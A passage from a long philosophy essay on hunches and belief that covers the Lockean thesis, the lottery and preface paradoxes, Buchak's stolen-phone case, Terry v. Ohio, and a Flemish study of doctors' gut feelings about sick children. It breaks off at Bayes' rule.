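Clarke reports that philosophers disagree about which answer is obvious. He suspects that most people feel pulled both ways, because losing is almost certain but not quite. Reasoning from "this ticket will lose" would clearly be a mistake. If the prize is $1,000, someone who used that sentence as a premise would sell the ticket for a penny, but someone who reasoned from the 0.99 chance of losing would want about $10.

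The best-known argument for answering "yes" relies on the Lockean thesis, the view that it is rational to believe something exactly when one's rational credence in it is above some threshold. Richard Foley named it after Locke, who had linked assent to probability.

The threshold might seem arbitrary, but there is a way to derive one. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, introduces a character who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Suppose a true belief is worth R to her, a false one costs W, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. If her credence in a proposition is c, the expected value of believing it is

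c × R − (1 − c) × W.

This is above zero when c is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, so that R = 1 and W = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Dorst uses this kind of reasoning in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* to argue that the Lockean thesis follows from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

At a threshold of 0.8, believing that your ticket will lose has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95, so you should believe it. For the mechanic, believing that the pump is faulty has an expected value of 0.4 − 2.4 = −2, so she does better to suspend judgment, though her suspicion is still reasonable.

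The derivation moves the arbitrary choice from the threshold to the values of R and W, because it does not determine how bad a false belief is. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) uses R = 0.4 and W = 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.6. Sankey's credence was exactly 0.6, so believing and suspending judgment would have been equally good for him. The threshold does at least have a lower limit of one half. If truths mattered more than errors, it would fall below that limit, and someone with a credence of 0.5 in a proposition would have to believe both it and its negation. These values also concern only whether the belief is true or false. What a person could lose by *acting* on it is a separate matter, discussed later in the case of the sick child.

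### The lottery paradox

The Lockean thesis conflicts with two other attractive principles. One is closure, which says that a rational person's beliefs include whatever follows logically from them taken together. The other is consistency, which says that a rational person doesn't believe things that cannot all be true. Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 how a lottery sets them against each other. With a threshold of 0.8, the argument goes like this:

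1. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. By the Lockean thesis, you should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100.
2. Together, these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose. By closure, you should believe that too.
3. You know the rules, so you also believe that one ticket will win.
4. The beliefs in steps 2 and 3 cannot both be true, so you have violated consistency.

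The problem is that small risks add up. Your credence that the first 19 tickets will all lose is 0.81, which is above the threshold. For the first 20 tickets it is 0.80, which is not above the threshold, and for all 100 it is zero.

A higher threshold only requires a bigger lottery. If the threshold is 0.999, the paradox returns with 10,000 tickets, each of which has a 0.9999 chance of losing.

The evidence in a lottery is purely statistical, and nothing about a particular ticket suggests that it will lose. (This feature matters much more when the evidence is about people.) But David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, shows that this can't be the whole explanation of the puzzle. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that every similar book has turned out to contain errors, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too.

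Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that they are all true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.95. By the Lockean thesis, she should believe each of the 300 claims and also believe that at least one of them is false, but those 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

The preface case is harder to dismiss than the lottery. Many people are happy to say that you shouldn't believe your ticket will lose, but telling a careful historian that she shouldn't believe anything in her own book is much less comfortable.

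### Giving up closure

Foley keeps the Lockean thesis and rejects closure. The author may believe each claim without believing that all are true, and the lottery player may believe that each ticket will lose without believing that they all will. Their beliefs still can't all be true, so Foley also has to allow that a rational person's beliefs can be inconsistent in this way.

The values that gave the threshold support this. If you believe of each ticket that it will lose, you are guaranteed 99 true beliefs and one false one, for a total of 99 − 4 = 95. If you suspend judgment on all of them, your total is 0. Suspending judgment on just one ticket would make your beliefs consistent, but it would lower your expected total by 0.95, because that ticket will almost certainly lose too. Someone who cares only about truth and error in this way will therefore accept one guaranteed mistake to have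 99 true beliefs.

A Lockean can also keep part of closure. Anything that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief, so it passes the threshold too. The problem arises only when beliefs are combined.

But combining beliefs is a large part of reasoning. Williamson gives a simple case in which you learn from one source that A or B is true and from another that A is false, so you infer B. If your credence in each premise is 0.8, your credence in B may be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. If the threshold for belief is 0.75, you could believe both premises and be right not to believe the conclusion.

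Rejecting closure also sounds odd in particular cases. Holguín imagines someone who thinks that B will be at a party and thinks that C will be there, but wouldn't say she thinks both will be there. It would not sound odd for her to say that she is highly confident of each but not of both. Holguín takes this as evidence that thinking something is not the same as being highly confident of it. But the oddness may arise because there are only two guests. Someone who expects each of 300 guests to come can sensibly say that she doesn't expect all 300 to come.

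### Requiring a credence of 1

The opposite reply is to keep closure and raise the threshold for rational belief to a credence of 1. A rational player then doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. Combining beliefs doesn't add risk either, since the conjunction of two propositions with a credence of 1 also has a credence of 1. In earlier work, Clarke was one of the philosophers who identified belief with maximal credence, though they deny that maximal credence amounts to certainty.

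On this view, if the author's credence in each claim is 0.99, she believes none of them. If it is 1, she must also have a credence of 1 that her book contains no errors, and what she wrote in the preface makes no sense. Every suspicion also falls short of belief, and so do most everyday convictions, unless people have a credence of 1 in many things that could turn out to be false.

Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 is not enough for belief. He imagines Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance of tails coming up at least once is 1, and so is her credence. But she cautiously forms no belief either way, and heads comes up every time. According to Williamson, she has made no mistake, though she would have made one if she had believed that tails would come up.

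Indira has a lottery problem too. Each infinite sequence of heads and tails has a probability of zero, so her credence that any given sequence won't occur is 1. If she believed this of every sequence, she would rule out every possible result, although she knows that one will happen.

Williamson makes a similar argument about a finite lottery. Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets and a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but she too forms no belief about whether it will. Her ticket wins. Williamson says she wasn't wrong about anything, so she can't have believed it would lose. A Lockean could agree that someone in Lottie's position can lack the belief and still say that she ought to have it. The case shows more convincingly that belief differs from high credence than that Lottie is right to withhold belief. To defend her withholding it, Williamson appeals to a controversial rule that one should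 believe only what one knows, and Lottie knows that she doesn't know her ticket will lose.

### When high probability and closure fit together

The Lockean thesis and closure conflict only in some cases. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) prove exactly which cases these are, for any finite set of possibilities that each have a probability above zero.

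Suppose you have lost your umbrella. Your credence is 0.6 that it is at the office, 0.3 that it is on the bus, 0.05 that it is in a café and 0.05 that it is at a friend's house. Say you believe anything with a credence of at least 0.7. You then believe that the umbrella is at the office or on the bus (0.9) and that it isn't on the bus (0.7). Together, these beliefs imply that it is at the office, but you don't believe that, because your credence in it is only 0.6. So closure fails.

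If the threshold is 0.8 instead, you no longer believe that the umbrella isn't on the bus. Your strongest belief is that it is at the office or on the bus, and everything else you believe follows from that, so closure holds. Closure also holds at a threshold of 0.6, where your strongest belief is that the umbrella is at the office.

This is possible because the probabilities contain what Flaminio and colleagues call a step, which is a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones put together. The bus is a step, because 0.3 is more than 0.05 + 0.05, and so is the office, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Flaminio and colleagues prove that a threshold between one half and 1 can give closed beliefs that go beyond what is certain if, and only if, there is at least one step. They also show that the more possibilities a person's strongest belief leaves open, the more probable it has to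 be. If it leaves two open, its probability must be above 2/3, and if it leaves four open, above 4/5.

In the 100-ticket lottery, every ticket is equally likely to win, so the probabilities have no step. Closure fails at any threshold from just over one half up to 0.99. Above 0.99 it holds, but only because you then believe nothing about the result except that some ticket will win.

The mechanic has no step either. The pump, at 0.4, is less probable than everything else combined. The wiring, at 0.2, is less probable than the minor faults combined, and the minor faults are all equally probable. So if she wants her beliefs to be both Lockean and closed, she can't believe anything about which part is faulty beyond what she is certain of. Sankey does have a step, because the branch, at 0.6, is more probable than all the other causes combined, at 0.4. With a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, he can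 believe that a branch fell and still satisfy closure.

### Requiring stability

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory gives a reason to care about steps. On this theory, high probability is necessary for belief but not sufficient. Roughly, a rational person's beliefs must rest on a proposition that would stay probable if she learned something new that was compatible with it.

Ticket 1 has a 0.99 probability of losing. If you learn that every ticket except 1 and 2 has lost, that probability falls to 0.5, even though what you learned is compatible with ticket 1 losing. The belief that ticket 1 will lose is therefore not stable, and under the theory, you should not hold it. Sankey's hunch that a branch was the cause is more stable. If he learned that no car was involved, his credence in the branch would rise to 0.75, and it would rise to the same figure if he learned that the cause was either a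 branch or a car. Ruling out other causes can never lower it. If the threshold is one half, a proposition passes the stability test exactly when it rules out everything less probable than some step.

The theory therefore keeps closure and handles the lottery well, but it restricts what the author can believe. If we list every possible combination of true and false claims in her book, the only step comes at the very end, where a single combination with 299 false claims is more probable than the one with all 300 false. So the most she could stably believe about which of her claims are true is that they are not all false. She can believe more if she asks a less detailed question, such as whether a particular claim is true, but then her beliefs depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

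Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object to the idea of stability itself. In one of their examples, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance that this takes no more than seven flips is about 0.992, so with a threshold of 0.99 you can believe that heads will come by the seventh. If the first flip then lands tails, which is compatible with what you believed, you should expect heads by the eighth flip and no longer believe that it will come by the seventh. They think a reasonable person's beliefs should change in this way. They also argue that under a strengthened version of Leitgeb's theory, the only belief you could have about the number of flips, beyond what is certain, is that there will be just one, which seems absurd for a fair coin.

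### Making belief relative to a question

Goodman and Salow keep both closure and a probability threshold, but make belief relative to a question. To find out what you believe, you list the possible answers from most to least probable. You keep answers from the top of the list until their total probability reaches the threshold, treating tied answers alike, and rule out the rest. Your strongest belief is that one of the answers you kept is correct.

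This explains why people are torn over whether to believe that a lottery ticket will lose. If the question is "Will ticket 17 win?", the answer "no" has a probability of 0.99 and "yes" has a probability of 0.01. At a threshold of 0.8, you rule out "yes" and believe that the ticket will lose. If the question is "Which ticket will win?", all 100 answers are equally probable, so you can't rule any out, and you have no belief about whether ticket 17 will win. Relative to either question alone, your beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence.

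The view also gives the author something sensible to believe. When the question is whether a particular claim is true, she believes that it is. When the question is exactly which of the 300 claims are true, she leaves open only the combinations with up to four errors, since these have a total probability of about 0.82. She therefore believes that her book contains no more than four mistakes, which summarizes her position much better than the bare belief that the claims are not all mistakes.

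The drawback is that she can't combine answers to different questions. If someone asks her about the 300 claims one at a time, she will say "yes, that's true" 300 times, and each answer will express a belief. But she can't conclude from them together that the book is free of errors.

Holguín's theory of guessing has the same feature, and he gives an example in which it is harder to accept. Your sources say there is a 40 per cent chance that James Bond is in London and a 20 per cent chance each for Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. If asked which city you think he is in, you can reasonably answer London, and if asked which country, Germany. But if you gave both answers in a row, you would seem to think that London is in Germany. Holguín admits that ordinary speakers don't notice that "think" depends on a question, but replies that they miss such shifts elsewhere. In one sense Ann can speak Finnish,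 because she could learn it, and in another sense she can speak only English, yet it sounds contradictory to say both at once.

Despite this similarity, the two theories disagree about the first lottery. Goodman and Salow require a belief to be sufficiently probable, so at a threshold of 0.8 nobody believes that A will win with 48 tickets. They accept that people often use the English word "believe" for their best guesses, but they regard this as a weaker notion than their own.

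### Which hunches are beliefs?

The table applies these views to the mechanic's hunch, Sankey's hunch and the lottery ticket. The first five rows show what a person may rationally believe, and the last shows what it takes to have the belief at all.

| View | "The pump is faulty" (0.4) | "A branch fell" (0.6) | "My ticket will lose" (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak belief, in Holguín's version | Yes, if the question is which part is faulty | Yes | Yes, if the question is about that ticket |
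| Lockean thesis, threshold 0.8 | No | No | Yes |
| Credence of 1 | No | No | No |
| Stability, threshold one half, all possible answers listed | No | Yes | No |
| Goodman and Salow, threshold 0.8 | No | No | Yes, if the question is about that ticket |
| Outright belief, in Williamson's sense | Only if she is disposed to rely on it | Only if he is disposed to rely on it | Only if you are disposed to rely on it |

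The mechanic's suspicion can be a rational belief on the weak view, but not on the other four. Sankey's stronger hunch counts as a rational belief on the weak view, on the stability theory, and on the Lockean thesis if the threshold is below 0.6. The stability theory lets him believe in the branch with a credence of 0.6, but doesn't let you believe that your ticket will lose with a credence of 0.99. That looks strange if belief is just a matter of confidence, but less so if a belief should survive the elimination of its rivals, since Sankey's would and yours might not.

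Part of this disagreement is verbal. Holguín accepts that if his theory is right, weak belief can't play much of the role philosophers have wanted belief to play, such as supplying premises for decisions. He suggests that these philosophers may have been studying being *sure* instead. He and Williamson could agree that the mechanic's best guess is the pump and that she isn't ready to rely on it, and disagree only about whether to call her guess a belief.

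Williamson's test is also the only one in the table based on what she is disposed to do rather than on her credences, but it takes some care to apply. She may order a new pump only because it is the cheapest thing to try first. Similarly, engineers rely on Newton's mechanics because it is close enough for their purposes, though they know it is strictly false. If she fitted the new pump and told the owner to collect the car without first starting the engine to check, that would be better evidence of belief.

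## A stolen phone and a police stop: suspecting a person

A hunch about a person, unlike one about a fuel pump, can be unfair as well as mistaken. Some philosophers think this difference shows that belief has a role that credence can't fill.

### A likely thief

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines that you leave a seminar room to get a drink and come back to find your iPhone stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and you don't know either of them well. Your only evidence about who took it is that men are (let's say) 10 times more likely than women to steal iPhones.

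On those figures, men commit 10 out of every 11 such thefts, so your credence that Jake took the phone should be 10/11, or about 0.91. If you had to bet on one of them and only money was at stake, you should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did it. If you accused him, he could fairly complain that you know something about men in general but nothing about him in particular.

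Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time tells you she saw Jake take yours. Your credence should be 0.90, slightly lower than before, but this time it seems reasonable to believe that he took it. No fixed threshold can produce this result, because 0.91 meets any threshold that 0.90 meets. The stakes are the same in both cases, so they can't have moved the threshold either. Unlike the lottery paradox, this argument doesn't depend on closure.

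In another version, you believe that Jake is the thief because he looks guilty. Then you learn that the look was a bad reaction to cold medicine and, at the same time, that men are far more likely than women to steal. Buchak thinks you would stop believing that Jake is the thief, even though your credence that he is would go up.

Her tentative explanation is causal. If Jake took the phone, his guilt caused his guilty look, and he wouldn't have looked that way otherwise. But he would have been a man whether or not he took it. Credences reflect how strongly two things are correlated, not whether one causes the other, so someone who knew all your credences still couldn't work out what you ought to believe.

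A credence based on statistics can be slightly harder to overturn than one based on a witness, though one might expect the opposite. Suppose a new witness, also right 90 per cent of the time, says Barbara took the phone. Your credence in Jake's guilt falls from 0.91 to 0.53 if you started with the statistic, and from 0.90 to 0.50 if you started with the first witness. Buchak gets much the same result in a calculation about buses.

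Martin Smith has a different explanation, which *Belief, credence, and evidence* (Jackson 2018) discusses alongside the phone case. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if we would need an explanation if the belief turned out false despite that evidence. If the witness is wrong, there must be some explanation. She might have lied, for example, or mistaken Barbara for Jake. But if you had only the statistic and Barbara turned out to be the thief, there would be nothing to explain, since women commit one in 11 such thefts.

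Jackson also gives a similar case without an accusation. You know that either a man or a woman is wearing a hat, and that men are 10 times more likely to wear hats. Jackson thinks you still shouldn't believe that the man is wearing it, even though nobody would be hurt if you were wrong. If that is right, the problem with believing that Jake is the thief isn't only moral.

### Why blame might need belief

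Buchak then argues that belief matters even for an ideally rational person who could keep track of every credence. On her account, you should blame someone if and only if you believe (or perhaps know) that they did wrong, and the amount of blame should depend on how bad the act was, not on your credence.

Suppose you have a credence of 0.99 that one person shoplifted a candy bar and a credence of 0.2 that another stole from a hungry orphan. You would feel mildly indignant at the first person and not blame the second at all. But if the second theft is 10 times as bad, its expected badness is 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.99 for the candy bar. If you blamed people in proportion to expected badness, you would therefore blame the second person about twice as much as the first.

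People sometimes seem to blame someone only partly. If a colleague misses a meeting and may have had a good excuse, you might be guarded in your annoyance. Buchak suggests comparing this with your attitude to a colleague who arrived a little late and certainly had no excuse. If blame simply followed credence, the two attitudes should sometimes be exactly alike. But being half-ready to be very annoyed doesn't feel like being slightly annoyed, so the comparison seems to support her.

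A philosopher who wants to do without belief can try treating blame as an action with benefits and harms. Blaming an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one off, and the difference grows with the seriousness of the charge, which would explain why serious charges need better evidence. But to get the phone case right, this philosopher also has to count it as especially bad to blame people on statistics alone. Buchak objects that a large enough benefit could still outweigh this, whereas we think it is *never* acceptable to blame someone for stealing just because 99.9 per cent of people like him steal. She admits that her opponent could give the added consideration enough weight to depart only slightly from our ordinary judgments. This is the weakest point in her argument, since few people's intuitions are precise enough to distinguish "never" from "almost never".

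If she is right, "I suspect Jake, but I don't believe he did it" has a practical use. To blame someone, you first settle what happened and then ask how bad it was. If you only suspect Jake, you haven't settled what happened, so you aren't yet entitled to resent him, though you may be entitled to bet on his guilt.

### When a high credence is offensive too

Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, start from a similar case, in which almost everyone in your workplace speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. It would be ridiculous, on that basis alone, to resent a particular colleague for badmouthing you. They agree with Buchak about this but doubt that the difference between belief and credence explains it.

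In one of their examples, someone has statistics suggesting that members of an ethnic group tip badly, and concludes that a man from that group at the next table is a bad tipper. This seems offensive, but concluding that he is *probably* a bad tipper seems just as offensive. If so, you don't avoid insulting Jake by having a credence of 0.91 in his guilt instead of believing he is guilty.

They also think statistics alone can justify a belief. You presumably believe that your close friends don't have the same four-digit PIN as you, and your only evidence is the number of possible PINs. The example counts against the view that statistics alone can never justify belief, but Buchak claims only that they fail to in *some* cases. It is a stronger objection to Smith's account, because a shared PIN would be a coincidence that needed no special explanation.

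Their first point is harder to answer. If you draw a ball at random from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red, your credence that it is red should be 0.2, no matter what is at stake. In the same way, your evidence about Jake seems to determine what your credence should be. You must then either think badly of him or have a credence that is too low for your evidence. Enoch and Spectre call this almost an impossibility proof.

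In real cases, there is usually some reason not to rely on the statistic alone. The figure of 0.91 depends on Jake and Barbara being typical of men and women in general, and people who attend seminars may not be. If you had known Jake for years, his sex would probably add nothing to what you knew of his character, so counting the statistic as well would be counting the same evidence twice. You might also have only this evidence because you investigated badly, for example by looking up thefts by sex before asking whether anyone else came into the room. Enoch and Spectre accept all these points but don't think they fully explain why resenting Jake seems wrong. It would still seem wrong in a case where none of them applied.

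### Stable belief in guilt

Another proposal returns to the idea that a belief should survive the elimination of its rivals. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, argues that a court should convict exactly when it would be rational to believe the defendant guilty, and uses Leitgeb's stability theory to determine when that belief is rational.

In his main example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and a video shows this without showing who held back. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random. The probability that he is guilty is 0.99, but it is unstable for the same reason as a lottery ticket's probability of losing. If the evidence is instead a witness who makes it 99 per cent likely that this prisoner took part, the only question is whether she is right about him. There are then two possibilities, his guilt and his innocence, so the belief that he is guilty is stable and the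 court may believe her.

This explains the prison yard well, but not Jake's case. There are only two suspects, Jake (with probability 10/11) and Barbara (1/11), so the belief that Jake did it is stable. Günther accepts this kind of result. He imagines two football spectators, exactly one of whom got in without paying. One sat in a section where 99 per cent of people hadn't paid, and the other in a section where 1 per cent hadn't. He doesn't think it irrational to believe that the first is the culprit. He counts evidence as purely statistical only when it makes all the possibilities equally likely, which this evidence doesn't.

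The answer also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. You could think of your theft as one of 11 similar thefts, exactly one of which a woman committed, and ask which one that was. That question has 11 equally likely answers, and the belief that it wasn't your theft is no more stable than the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Günther advises using the simplest division that leaves out nothing relevant, which here means just Jake and Barbara. So anyone who shares Buchak's reaction to the phone case needs another explanation for it.

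### Statistics in court

Courts are often reluctant to rely on statistics alone, and Buchak cites this in support of her view. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (*Florida State University Law Review*), Krauss argues that they should be willing to. Krauss argues that the main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, and that ignoring good evidence harms victims and may leave a guilty defendant free to harm others. Philosophers have suggested many things that statistical evidence lacks, such as a causal link to the crime. Krauss grants that they may be right, but asks why that should matter to a court if the evidence is accurate.

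He adds that courts already rely on statistics more than philosophers tend to realise. US appeal courts have upheld convictions in which the only evidence was a DNA match from a database search. When patients couldn't show which company made the generic drug they took, some courts made every manufacturer pay in proportion to its market share.

Neither practice weakens Buchak's argument about blame much. A DNA match is statistical in that experts report it with a probability, but the sample would almost certainly not have matched the defendant if he hadn't left it. The match therefore has the causal link that is missing in Jake's case. The drug companies pay according to the probability that each is responsible, which is how a system based on credence would work, but nobody has to decide which company to resent. Krauss himself makes a similar point when he replies to Buchak that a civil trial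 may have little to do with blame.

Civil cases can still go wrong without any blame. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid the $1 ticket price, and nobody knows which ones. The probability that any given spectator didn't pay is 0.501, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The organisers could sue everyone separately and collect $1,000, though they are owed only $501. Krauss suggests charging each spectator about half the ticket price instead. The total would be right, but 499 people would be paying for something they hadn't done.

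Krauss also questions Buchak's intuitions directly. Some people may find that they believe Jake took the phone, or that a high credence is enough for them to blame him. Anyone who reacts this way has no reason to accept her argument, which starts from the opposite reaction.

### Terry v. Ohio

Long before a trial, a police officer has to decide what a suspicion allows him to do. The leading U.S. case on this is the Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968).

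On the afternoon of October 31, 1963, Detective Martin McFadden was on patrol in plain clothes in downtown Cleveland, where he had watched for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30 years. He noticed two strangers, John Terry and Richard Chilton, standing on a corner. He could not say what first drew his attention to them, only that "they didn't look right to me at the time".

McFadden watched from a shop entrance. One of two men walked along the street, looked into a store window, went on a little way, turned back, looked into the same window again and rejoined the other. Then the second man did the same. They made about a dozen of these trips, and a third man, Katz, came up and spoke to them briefly. After 10 to 12 minutes they left in the direction Katz had taken. McFadden now suspected they were planning a robbery and feared they had a gun. He followed them, found them talking to Katz outside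 another store and asked for their names. When they mumbled something, he grabbed Terry and patted down his clothes. Terry and Chilton each had a revolver, and Katz was unarmed.

Terry argued that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one. The opinion, as reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, requires an officer to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion. It gives no weight to an "inchoate and unparticularized suspicion or 'hunch'".

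When McFadden first noticed the men, he had a hunch. He followed it up, and ten minutes later he had facts that he could describe to a judge. The justices thought it would have been poor police work for someone with his experience not to investigate further. They objected only to laying hands on someone because of a hunch.

Reasonable suspicion is therefore a fairly low standard, and each higher standard allows the state to do more. Reasonable suspicion permits a brief stop and, if the officer reasonably fears a weapon, a pat-down of the outer clothing. An arrest requires probable cause, which means facts that would justify believing that the person has committed or is committing a crime. The trial court had found that McFadden lacked probable cause before he felt the gun. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, objected to letting police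 search on reasonable suspicion. He argued that a judge could not have issued a warrant to search Terry without probable cause, so the ruling gave police officers a power that judges lacked.

### Putting numbers on the ladder

These standards could be read as thresholds for credence. In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked all US federal judges to put a percentage on each of nine legal standards. On average, those who replied put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent, probable cause at a little under 50 per cent and reasonable suspicion at about 30 per cent.

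The figure for probable cause is surprising because that standard requires facts that would justify a *belief*. If the judges' average is right, an officer can have grounds to believe that someone committed a crime even when that person more likely didn't. This fits better with the view that a belief can be just a best guess than with any ordinary version of the Lockean thesis.

The averages hide a good deal of disagreement. Judicature's *legal standards by the numbers* describes a survey in which about a third of the judges who answered put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, a third at 90 or 95 per cent, and a third at 80 per cent. One judge who wrote about the results dismissed the attempt to quantify the standard as "a search for fool's gold". McCauliff found that lawyers also disagree about whether the standards measure the amount of evidence or how convinced the decision-maker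 is. Aquinas drew a similar distinction between two senses of "certitude".

Your credence of 0.91 that Jake took the phone is slightly above the judges' average for a criminal conviction, but it is hard to imagine a prosecutor even charging him on that evidence. Buchak thinks that reasonable suspicion isn't just a level of credence either. She imagines a police officer at a checkpoint who knows that drivers from a certain group are more often impaired on that stretch of road. She thinks he shouldn't stop more of them, even if doing so might make everyone safer, because it implies a judgment about each driver's character. But a doctor choosing between two drugs should take into account that a condition is more common in a patient's group, since the prescription implies no such judgment.

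The *Terry* test requires "specific and articulable facts". The statistic about men is articulable, since you can state it in one sentence, but it isn't specific, because it applies equally to any man who has been near an iPhone.

### Does the law undervalue hunches?

A defender of hunches can object that the line between facts and intuitions is less clear than the Court assumed. Looking into a shop window is innocent, but McFadden's 30 years on the job made a dozen such looks seem sinister to him. The skill he used to interpret those facts may also have made the men look wrong to him in the first place. If so, a rule that counts only what an officer can put into words excludes some of what he knows, and favours officers who explain themselves well over those who are good at spotting criminals.

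That argument works only if the hunches are usually good, and the record of police stops in New York gives reason to doubt that they are. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge examined 4.4 million stops by the city's police between January 2004 and June 2012. Officers frisked the person in about half of the stops, and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of those frisks. In 88 per cent of the stops, they neither made an arrest nor issued a summons. If an officer should be about 30 per cent sure that someone has a weapon before frisking him, the frisks should have found weapons about 20 times as often as they did.

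The figures aren't a test of pure hunches, however, because officers had to record a reason for each stop. They often ticked a box marked "furtive movements", which is too vague to be worth much as a reason. Requiring officers to give reasons does little good if almost any reason is accepted.

The figures also suggest that some of the officers' suspicion didn't come from skill. They found weapons in 1.0 per cent of their stops of Black people and 1.4 per cent of their stops of white people. One plausible explanation is that they stopped Black people on less evidence. An officer who can't say why a man looks suspicious can't rule out race as the reason.

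### Improbable hunches and unexplained hunches

When lawyers dismiss something as a mere hunch, they may mean that it is probably wrong or that the person who has it can't give grounds for it. A hunch can have either defect without the other.

Suppose a security guard sees a customer hurry out of a shop with one hand inside his coat. She can describe exactly what she saw, but of the 100 people she has stopped for doing this, only five had stolen anything, so the probability that this customer has is about 0.05. Her colleague sometimes gets a feeling about a customer that neither he nor anyone else can explain. According to the shop's records, 80 of the last 100 people he picked out had stolen something, so the probability that his next hunch is right is about 0.8.

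The colleague might say that he can state a ground for his hunch, which is that he is usually right. This is a statistic, but a better one than the statistic about Jake, because something about the customer is presumably causing the feeling, much as a theft causes a witness to report it. If Buchak is right that causes matter, the colleague's hunch might even justify a belief.

But the customer can't answer "I had a feeling about you", whereas if the first guard tells him that he was hurrying, he can explain that he was late for a bus. A judge can't assess such a feeling either, and the *Terry* opinion requires specific facts partly so that a neutral judge can later review what the officer did. So the requirement to state grounds is at least partly about accountability, and it doesn't imply that hunches without stated grounds are irrational. Accountability matters when you use force against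 someone, but not when Sankey walks up his own drive to look for a branch.

### Whether suspicion can wrong someone

If Jake found out what you were thinking, he might feel wronged even if you never accused him. Rima Basu has argued that a belief can wrong the person it is about, whether or not anyone acts on it. Enoch and Spectre reject this view. They also think it wouldn't explain what is bad about statistical resentment, because a high credence seems as offensive as a belief, and a rational person has no choice about her credence once she has the evidence.

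They also give an example with no victim. Suppose that analytic philosophers are very often brave enough to speak truth to power, and you praise two of them for their courage on that basis alone. The praise would be silly in much the same way as the resentment, but it would hardly wrong them. So part of what is bad about resenting Jake is unrelated to harming him.

Someone who agrees with Basu could reply that suspecting Jake means treating him as the person to watch, as well as having a credence. Unlike a credence, how you treat him is partly under your control. Buchak's example is a shopkeeper who wonders whether to keep a close eye on a teenager because many teenagers shoplift. Watching her might save him money, but he would be treating her as untrustworthy, and he may well feel torn. If he wrongs her, he more plausibly does so by following her around the shop than by knowing the statistics.

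Francis Bacon wrote in his essay "Of Suspicion" (1625) that the best way to moderate suspicions is to "account upon such suspicions as true, and yet to bridle them as false". He meant that you should take precautions, so that you come to no harm if the suspicion is correct, but otherwise keep it in check. He also thought that people suspect much because they know little, and should therefore try to find out more.

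This works best when the precautions don't harm the suspect. You can lock the phone remotely and change your passwords as if Jake had it, and he is no worse off if he doesn't. But to guard against being shot, McFadden had to grab Terry in the street and pat down all three men, one of whom turned out to be unarmed. In cases like that, you can't prepare for the suspicion being true while treating the suspect as though it were false, so the suspicion needs better grounds.

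Bacon also suggested telling the suspect frankly what you suspect, since you will learn more and he will be more careful in future. He made an exception for people of bad character, who he thought would never be loyal again once they knew they were suspected. You don't know Jake well enough to tell whether he is one of them. But you can avoid singling him out by asking both him and Barbara whether they saw anyone touch the phone.

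## A sick child: acting on a hunch that is probably wrong

Unlike Jake, who could fairly complain if you suspected him of theft on slight grounds, a child with a fever has no reason to complain about a doctor who suspects something worse than a virus. The child may be much better off if the doctor acts on the suspicion. The question is how probable a suspicion has to be before someone should act on it.

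In one case from Belgium, a five-year-old was drowsy and vomiting, did not laugh, and was eating and drinking less than usual, but had a normal temperature. The doctor thought the child had a stomach virus and a cold, but also had a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong. The doctor did not refer the child, who later went into hospital with a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

### The study in Flanders

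That child was one of 3,890 in a study by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*. The children, aged 16 or under, had seen a GP or community paediatrician in Flanders about an illness that had lasted no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill, judging by the history and examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling, which the researchers defined as an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why.

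A panel that had not seen these answers then worked out which children had a serious infection, such as pneumonia or a kidney infection, that kept them in hospital for at least 24 hours. There were 21. The most useful group for studying hunches is the 3,369 children whom the doctors had judged not to be seriously ill:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
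| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

If the doctors had acted on every gut feeling in this group, they might have caught two of the six infections they missed, but with 44 false alarms.

### How much the feeling should change the doctor's mind

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false. The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection (33 per cent) and 44 of the 3,363 without one (1.3 per cent), so the likelihood ratio for a gut feeling was about 25.5.

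Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines this ratio with the risk before the evidence came in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

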